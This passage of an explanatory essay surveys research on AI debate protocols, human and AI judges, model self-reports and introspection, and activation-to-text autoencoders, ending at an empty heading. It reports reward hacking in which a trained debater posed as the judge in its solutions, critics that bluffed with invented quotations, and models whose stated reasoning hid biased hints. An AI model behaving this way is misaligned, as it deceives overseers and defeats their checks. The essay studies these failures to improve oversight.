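The judge can't rule against a debater just because their argument is too long to search, because the honest debater may also have a long argument, such as a proof that the fast test works. The liar can then say that the proof contains a mistake somewhere, so both sides make the same complaint. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of N. But for all the physics questions they studied, they think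 a debater could make dishonest arguments that nobody could tell from honest ones.

The liar can follow their recipe without knowing where the mistake is. The debater chooses a smaller claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process. Eventually it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

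Honest arguments can also be so long and delicate that the judge has to be at least 99 per cent sure of each final claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect. If an argument has 30 steps that must all hold, and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each, the whole argument has a 74 per cent chance of being right, assuming the errors are independent. At 96 per cent per step, the chance is 29 per cent.

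### Making the critic give odds

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, tries to solve this problem by no longer asking the critic to find the mistake. The critic, or estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
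4. They repeat the process with that claim. The prover scores points if the estimator's new figures disagree with its old ones in the direction the prover predicted.
5. A person judges the last claim, and the prover scores again if the verdict shows that the estimator was wrong in the predicted direction.

When the prover claims that N is prime, the estimator can answer that at least one of the ten smaller claims must be false and treat all ten as equally suspect. To score, the prover would have to name a range where the estimator's suspicion is clearly too high or too low, which it can't do without knowing roughly where the factors are. A mistake that neither side can find now counts against the prover, because it made the argument.

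An honest prover can be sure of winning only under two assumptions. It must know the answer to every smaller claim it relies on, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that a majority do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study creates at most a 4 per cent doubt about the claim. For an argument with 30 steps that must all hold, ρ is 30, and a 1 per cent doubt about each step could add up to 30 per cent.

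A prover with a correct but fragile argument tends to lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety, leading people to reject some true claims but not to accept false ones. They suggest leaving fragile arguments, such as mathematical proofs, to the proof checker Lean and using debate for messier evidence. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

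In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since found a protocol that works on each individual question for the same kind of argument. If the critic shows that the prover's argument is too fragile, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument. If the prover lies about the drug, at least a quarter of the studies it counts as favourable are not, so a random pick catches the lie at least one time in four. If the prover had claimed only that 50 of 99 studies were favourable, the critic might have had to check all 50.

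The number of debates needed grows with each round of splitting. If an argument has three levels, each as stable as the drug example, one debate catches a lie with a chance of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. To be 95 per cent sure of catching it, people would need 191 debates, each ending in a human ruling. That is a lot for one question, but far fewer than the 970,299 rulings needed to check everything if each level had 99 parts. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement purely as a source of answers.

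Real AI systems may not learn to play these games as the theorems assume. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can find. But the models had only about a billion weights, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so the models' limited ability may explain much of the result.

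### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test with human judges. The team wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and then concluded they were not viable.

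The 507 participants were spread over five conditions. In the basic debate condition, each person chose the statement they believed, read a debate and then chose again. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. In the comparison condition, known as consultancy, a single copy argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. The researchers also ran debates with AI models as judges:

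| Judge and method | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single advocate | 51.25% | 48.75% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People's accuracy improved after a debate but not after arguments from a single advocate. However, judging from the percentages, the basic debate condition had only about 90 people, so the improvement amounts to around 15 more correct answers. The debate group also happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. After the arguments, the two human groups were nine points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

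Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Across the conditions in which individuals read a debate on the same question, 61 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 74 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Groups did best when the researchers combined their members' answers by a vote weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again added nothing to accuracy.

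These debates were also much simpler than the ones in the theory. Nobody split a claim into parts, and the questions were factual, with answers a specialist could look up. So the experiment shows that two opposed advocates can inform people better than they informed themselves, but not that people can judge a long argument from one piece of it.

### Weaker AI models as judges

The results for AI judges matter because training requires far more rulings than people can supply. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, and Gemma, a small model, may have been too weak to assess the arguments. Adding judges didn't reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge that was alone in having the right answer abandoned it 26 per cent of the time, while one that was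 alone in having the wrong answer corrected it only 18 per cent of the time.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps a weaker judge, using programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

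In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections rather than check them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models. After adding mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) described the condition more simply in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, saying that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability.

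### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

A debater trained for long enough will find whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this with a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model trained on competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, rewarded the solutions it judged correct. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

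Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising, while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. It had learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic. Thirty per cent of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90 per cent of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

When the model trained alongside a critic that won whenever the model lost, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. Training with the judge alone fell 4.7 points short of that, and debate recovered 2.1 of those points, or 45 per cent of the gap. The stability may matter more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

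This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the author reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, though the author then resorted to capital letters and accusations. Telling the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

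Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. They also describe a parallel experiment in which the solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics, so the researchers could see what had gone wrong by comparing the verdicts with the correct answers. A road authority that trained debaters to argue about urgency would have no correct answers for comparison, and might be unable to tell a merely persuasive critic from a good one.

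### A debate about the bridges

Suppose the chief engineer asks why the bridge system ranks bridge A above bridge B. The system can't argue, so two language models argue instead, entering files into the system to see how the ranks change. For simplicity, assume the system counts 300 small cues of equal weight, such as the tint of a stain, the date of a repair or the slope of the road. Of these, 180 favour A and 120 favour B. No single cue is decisive, because 29 of the 180 could be wrong and A would still come first.

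By the definition above, this argument is fairly stable. If A doesn't belong above B, at least 30 of the 180 cues must be wrong, so a randomly chosen cue has at least a one-in-six chance of being wrong. That stability seems useful for debate, though the engineer still has to rule on the chosen cue. They can see whether the stain is there, but the only evidence on whether a stain of that tint signals danger may be a faint pattern across thousands of old files. There may be no way to break that question into a smaller one that a person could settle by looking.

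Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowing something through step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed to check, from knowing it by learning from data. They point out that human experts, too, often know things for reasons that don't match any argument a layperson could follow, because the experts rely on concepts they trust from experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version of a computation that people can judge may be impossibly long, even when the AI system's own version is short. The debaters could split the ranking into individual multiplications and additions, but checking those would only confirm that the system had followed its weights, as Freivalds' test does.

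The debaters can usefully argue about cases and predictions. One might say that drilling into A's north joint will find deep rust, and the other that it won't. An inspector can settle that in a morning. The debate has then helped the authority choose an informative test. The result becomes part of the system's track record, but the engineer still doesn't know why A ranks above B.

Defenders of debate can reply that a critic doesn't need a decisive step if it can produce a counterexample. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the critic often gave one, such as an input on which a program would fail. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For the bridges, a critic could search for files like the one with two snapped cables, and the engineer could enter them to check that the critic hadn't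 invented the result.

This seems the most promising use of debate for a principle made of many small cues. But a counterexample elsewhere on the list is weak evidence about whether A belongs above B. This use of debate also depends on the engineer recognising a mistake, which is easier with programs, because the judge can work out what the code does with the input.

Suppose the critic shows that fresh paint moves a bridge up 200 places. The engineer may well rule against the system because this looks absurd, even though fresh paint could be a warning sign if repair crews paint first where rust has started to show through. The other debater could offer this explanation whether or not it was true, and the engineer could not tell from the argument alone. They would have to strip the paint from a few bridges and check for rust.

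## Putting the principle into words

The engineer could judge the fresh paint more confidently if someone wrote down how the system uses it. But the system's own explanation in the seller's chat window, such as "bridges with poor drainage rank higher", helps only if it matches how the system actually ranks bridges.

### Comparing reports with choices

Language models can both make decisions and describe them, so researchers can compare the two. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could have guessed, and then asked the models about them:

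1. They set up 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. The options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
2. For each character, they drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The character chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum.
3. They trained both models on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
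4. The models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights that the models were actually using.
5. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers.

The estimates in step 4 come from logistic regression, which looks for the weights wᵢ that best fit the choices in

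P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where S = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of options A and B on attribute i. The estimated weights correlated with the random ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned most of what the researchers wanted to teach them. The correlations between reported and estimated weights were lower:

| Reports by | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
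|---|---|---|
| The original models, before any of this training | .10 | −.01 |
| The models trained on choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same models after training in self-report | .74 | .75 |

The first row shows that common sense was not enough to guess the weights. The models also couldn't have worked them out by looking back at their own choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

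Squaring the correlation of .54 gives about .29, so the reports accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in the actual weights. Predicting the weights from the reports would give an average squared error 29 per cent smaller than guessing the average weight every time. The typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error, would shrink by only 16 per cent. With a correlation of .74, the reports account for 55 per cent of the variance, and the typical error shrinks by a third.

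We can also estimate roughly how well the reports would predict choices. Suppose the correlation c is the cosine of the angle between the reported and actual weights, and the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. Both sets of weights then favour the same option in a fraction 1 − arccos(c)/π of cases. This is about 68 per cent for a correlation of .54 and 77 per cent for .74, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

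Plunkett and colleagues could grade the models' reports only by comparing them with the models' behaviour. People hardly need such reports when they can estimate the weights from choices, but otherwise they have no way to grade them. The hope is that a model trained to report accurately in cases people can check will also do so in cases they can't. A third experiment gives this some support. The researchers tested the models on 100 new characters, for whom the models had only the preferences they held before the experiment. Training in self-report raised the correlations from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best figure that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about .80. But the researchers tested only weights on five named attributes, not any other kind of decision process.

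The bridge system can't give such reports because it produces only ranks. A chat window attached to it would be a second program. Unless the seller gave that program access to the bridge system's internal workings, it would have to learn about the ranking from the outside, as the engineers do.

### Where an accurate report comes from

Betley and colleagues had earlier trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that such self-descriptions require models to have access to their own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious about their own results. They point out that training a model on choices may also have taught it to give the matching description without introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also raises the possibility that the models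 were retrieving a stored fact about themselves rather than monitoring how they decide.

If later training changed how a model decides but not its stored description of how it decides, the model would keep giving the old description. A report that drew on the same internal information as the model's decisions should change with them.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for signs of such a shared source. They repeated the first experiment on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. Early in training, the largest model's choices correlated with the intended weights at .82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. Later, these correlations were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report. So for part of its training, the model followed a principle it could not state. Two smaller models learned to choose well,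 but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so the reports tended to be the wrong way round.

A network computes its output in a series of stages, called layers. Atkinson and colleagues found that the large model's preferences moved to earlier layers as its reports improved. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the later layers, which put things into words, to use it. To test this, they took a medium-sized model that reported its preferences badly and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

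Atkinson and colleagues then measured which of the trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged .34 in 32 models that reported accurately and .08 in 32 that did not. A judge could use this measure without understanding anything in the report. But they had selected only models with correlations above .9 or below .3, so it is unclear how well the method would sort models in between.

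### Reasons that did not drive the decision

An ordinary user asks for the main reason rather than five numbers. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a weighted sum like the one above to one set of choices, and it predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on new problems. The attribute a model named was the most influential one in the fitted formula only 61 per cent of the time.

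That is less impressive than it sounds, because every problem involved a trade-off, so at most three of the four attributes could favour the chosen option. Someone who named one of those at random would often be right. But the fitted formula is only an estimate and got a fifth of the choices wrong, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula. The results also varied widely. GPT-5-mini named the inferred attribute in 85 per cent of policy problems when it reasoned before answering, while GPT-5-nano without such reasoning did so in 37 per cent of software problems.

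Small models that haven't been trained to explain themselves can do much worse. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), their explanations matched in only 14 to 18 per cent of cases on three tasks, far fewer than after training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews experiments that count against the common reading of a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. When researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, the models often gave the same answer. Models also followed biased hints in the question without mentioning them in their reasoning. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the most advanced models also increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

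People make similar mistakes about themselves. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. As with the language models, the researchers could tell these reasons were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

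### Following a rule without stating it

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared people and models using a text game called Hero's Journey. In some of its tasks, a warrior must buy the right weapon before facing a guardian, which depends on the guardian's class and role. In one version, the class determines the weapon's size and the role determines its colour. The player isn't told this rule, but reads accounts of earlier fights that contain enough information to work it out, and then has to defeat new guardians.

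One score measured how efficiently a player succeeded. If trying every possibility would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With ten possibilities, success on the first attempt had an efficiency of 1, on the second 0.44 and on the tenth 0. A player's score was the average efficiency of their successes multiplied by their success rate. A second score measured how well they could describe the rule. People beat the strongest of six models by 13 per cent on the first score and 30 per cent on the second. Only seven people took part, so these margins are rough.

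People who missed the rule generally played inefficiently, but some models did fairly well on tasks where they could say almost nothing correct about the rule. Zheng and colleagues think these models were often copying. On one task, the models' success rate tracked the chance of being right by picking a weapon from the earlier accounts. If they were copying, they had no hidden rule to report. When a system fails to state the rule that people expect, it may be unable to describe what it does, or it may be doing something else. The game can't show how often either happens with principles learned in training, because the models had to find its rules in the prompt.

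People can't always state the rules they follow. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people's descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying. So a person or an AI system that describes a principle vaguely may still be applying a precise one.

### Turning internal states into text

Another approach is to translate what happens inside the model, so that nobody has to rely on what it reports about itself. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each word or part of a word. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published a tool that turns these activations into English. This is the tool that helped AI auditors in the hidden-objective game. It is called a natural language autoencoder and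 consists of two adapted copies of the model:

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record one activation, h.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. Its attempt is ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The quantity that training reduces is the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the two lists of numbers:

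L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the share of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always answered h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not reward true statements, or even readable English. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the scores kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

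The researchers tested some of the descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", which is evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstructed one, the rhyme did not change.

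In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and had relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account.

The descriptions also contain many false details. One, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such errors remained roughly as frequent throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion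 by other means.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that first links the activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If someone replaced the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction, not because the claim was false.

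The couplet does not answer this objection. Editing the description did change the rhyme, but that evidence came from intervening in the model and watching what it wrote, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld accept interventions as a proper test. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the researchers had misunderstood the feature, the answer probably would not have changed as they predicted.

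Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show what a human reader will learn from the descriptions. If a verbaliser consistently swapped the words "salt" and "depot", and the reconstructor swapped them back, the descriptions would mislead human readers but every score would stay the same.

Denamganaï also measured how much readers learn from real descriptions, using two publicly available models that are probably much smaller than Claude. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and false versions that changed one or two claims. Another model then had to pick out the true account, using only the autoencoder's description. Its score A was the share of false accounts that it placed below the true one, with ties counting as half. Because the wording of the accounts can give the answer away,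 Denamganaï also measured a floor F, the score with a description of some other conversation, and calculated the gain:

(A − F) / (1 − F)

For the first model, A was .615 and F was .563, a gain of 12 per cent, and for the second the gain was about 25 per cent. A judge that could read the conversation itself gained between 92 and 100 per cent. The descriptions were much better at showing which of several conversations they came from. They identified the activation, as Šekrst and Geld would expect, but gave little help in judging which detailed claims were true.

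In another test, more directly about what drives a decision, Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint and then without it, to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple statistical method could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) made 1,517 specific claims in such descriptions false, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. Dingeto calls this figure a lower bound because the method misses some claims that matter. In a small artificial setting, Dingeto also found that the two copies developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own tools by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating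 them into French. The scores barely fell, so codes are probably not a large problem in those tools.

The usual safeguard is to treat a description as a hypothesis and test it another way. Šekrst and Geld reply that other tests are missing in the cases that matter most, such as whether a model privately believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool reported this belief less often when they made the test prompts more realistic, but the same would happen if the activation only recorded how artificial the prompt looked. To tell these apart, researchers would need a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

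### Three tests for a stated principle

The chief engineer can test a statement about the bridge system in much the same way whether it comes from a chat window, an autoencoder or a colleague.

**Does it predict new cases?** The engineers take 200 pairs of bridges that weren't used to produce the statement. Using only the statement, they predict which bridge in each pair ranks higher, then check their predictions against the list. "Bridges in worse overall condition rank higher" may be too vague to give any predictions. "Bridges with poor drainage rank higher" gives some, but old bridges often drain badly, so the pairs that best tell the effect of drainage from that of age are those in which an old bridge drains well and a new one badly. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* describes a test of this kind, in which researchers asked GPT-4 to state a rule and classify objects,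 then checked whether the rule gave the same classifications.

**Does changing the stated factor change the decision?** The engineers enter the same bridge twice, once with good drainage and once with poor drainage. If the bridge's rank hardly changes, the recorded drainage probably isn't what determines it. Freedman and Toni tested a model similarly by removing an attribute, or setting it to "medium" for both options, and checking whether the model's choice changed. Drainage may still matter even if the rank stays the same, because the system may also detect poor drainage from stains in the photographs, which the engineers left unchanged. A change in rank shows only that drainage has some influence. If the system combines 300 small cues, changing any one of them could affect the rank, so the engineers also need to compare how much each cue changes it.

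A correct statement of the principle has to predict the system's mistakes as well as its successes. "The most urgent bridges come first" would predict most of the successes, but it would also predict that an unusual cable bridge with two snapped cables comes near the top, when the system ranks all such bridges last. Similarly, someone who thought that KataGo always correctly evaluates whether a group of stones is safe would have predicted its play well until somebody built a ring. Known failures are valuable because they show where the system's actual principle differs from the one people would like it to have. But somebody has to find these failures first, and a statement that predicts all the known ones may still miss others.

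The engineers must understand the statement well enough to apply it, but they don't need to trust its source or know why it works or how the system computes it. A guess that passes all three tests is better evidence about the system than a sincere but untested self-report.

Few short statements will predict every pair. If drainage and age predict 85 per cent of the pairs, the engineers have a partial account, and they should record that the other 15 per cent remain unexplained. Those pairs may depend on many small cues, or on something that people have no word for yet.

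### A true statement about the system

A statement that passes these tests describes the system correctly, but it could still be wrong about bridges. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this problem would remain even if the system's predictions were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful to the system. Reliability is the match between the system's outputs and what happens in the world, and faithfulness is the match between the explanation and the system. Neither shows that the system reaches its answers in the way the world produces the outcomes.

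For example, in the pneumonia project, "asthma lowers the risk of death" accurately described one of the learned rules but was wrong as medical advice. Someone could have used it to predict the system's output for new asthma patients, and changing the entry for asthma would have changed the estimated risk. The description even covered the cases where the system's output was dangerous.

Suppose a statement about the bridges' north-facing joints passes every test. The joints may fail because meltwater carries salt into them, or because the builders used a weaker steel on the same bridges. The ranks would be the same either way. Oh and Jin accept that explanations of a system can suggest hypotheses about the world if other evidence supports them. The engineers could look for that evidence by opening a few joints and testing the steel.

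## What people can do with an explanation: catching errors and learning new concepts

Most people who receive an explanation never test it as thoroughly as the engineers could. They only want to know whether to accept a particular answer. A few want to learn what the system has learned so that they can use it and argue with it themselves. An explanation that helps with one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

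### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Their example is a program that reports that a large maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A list of the features that influenced the program doesn't help the user check this answer, but a drawing of the path does, because anyone can trace it. For a single decision, it hardly matters whether the program found its answer by following that path.

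Fok and Weld set a demanding standard of success, under which a person and an AI system together must do better than either would alone. When people can verify the answers, even a poor adviser meets it. In one of their examples, Avery labels pictures correctly 80 per cent of the time. An AI system manages only 10 per cent, but its explanations always show whether it is right. Avery accepts its correct answers and labels the other pictures alone, so the share of correct labels is

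0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

What a user can verify also depends on the question. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the maze may still have another path. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them gives the user little evidence. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would be enough. That seems too optimistic, because the user could compare the three paths but could not see whether the program had missed a shorter one.

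The same style of explanation can help people check the answer to one question but not another. If a program highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm, the reader can accept the answer "Ulm". If it highlights a film reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader learns why it classed the review as positive but can't tell whether that is correct, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

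Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

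The bridge system could offer an explanation of this kind by marking a spot on a photograph. If an inspector finds a deep crack there, the high rank was justified. A statement that age contributed 30 per cent and traffic 20 per cent gives the inspector nothing to look at. But a marked spot can't justify a low rank, because one sound joint doesn't show that the others are sound. These explanations would therefore help the engineers catch false alarms, which waste a day's work, but not the dangerous bridges the system missed.

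### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to measure how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they reject wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. An AI model gave advice that was right for three quarters of the cars, and half the participants also read an explanation of the advice.

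Explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall accuracy is

0.75 × (share of correct advice accepted) + 0.25 × (share of wrong advice rejected)

which rose from 62.4 to 65.4 per cent. The explanations therefore did help, but mainly because participants agreed more often with an adviser that was usually right. Someone who accepted all the advice without looking at a single car would have scored 75 per cent.

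Half the participants also saw two separate assessments, one from the photographs and one from the technical data. This raised the acceptance of correct advice by 4.9 points and lowered the rejection of wrong advice by 6.1 points. If a is the share of advice that is right, the extra information improves accuracy only when

4.9a > 6.1(1 − a), or a > 0.55

With an adviser only slightly better than a coin toss, the same change in behaviour would have made people less accurate.

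The separate assessments changed decisions only when they agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. The participants couldn't have known this, and agreement between two sources is usually a good sign. It is more worrying that they did not change their decisions when they saw the assessments conflict, since a conflict is an obvious reason to look again.

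People did much better in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 208 participants considered eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on.

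| Experiment and group | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Used cars, explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| Fact-checking, no explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Fact-checking, verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Fact-checking, uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

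The last column shows how well people told good advice from bad. In the fact-checking experiment, the type of explanation made no reliable difference to this. The documents may have helped instead, as Fok and Weld would predict, because a document can settle a claim about windmills, while nothing in a car advertisement settles what the car is worth. Participants also reported using the documents more often than anything else, in 67.8 per cent of decisions. But the two tasks differ in many ways, and Warren and colleagues had no group without documents, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the documents.

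People checked less when they received a real explanation. Of the participants who didn't receive one, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups. Some people apparently read the explanation instead of the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, but the researchers had made sure that the explanations were clear and drew on the documents. Explanations written with less care could do more harm.

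### Explanations that mislead

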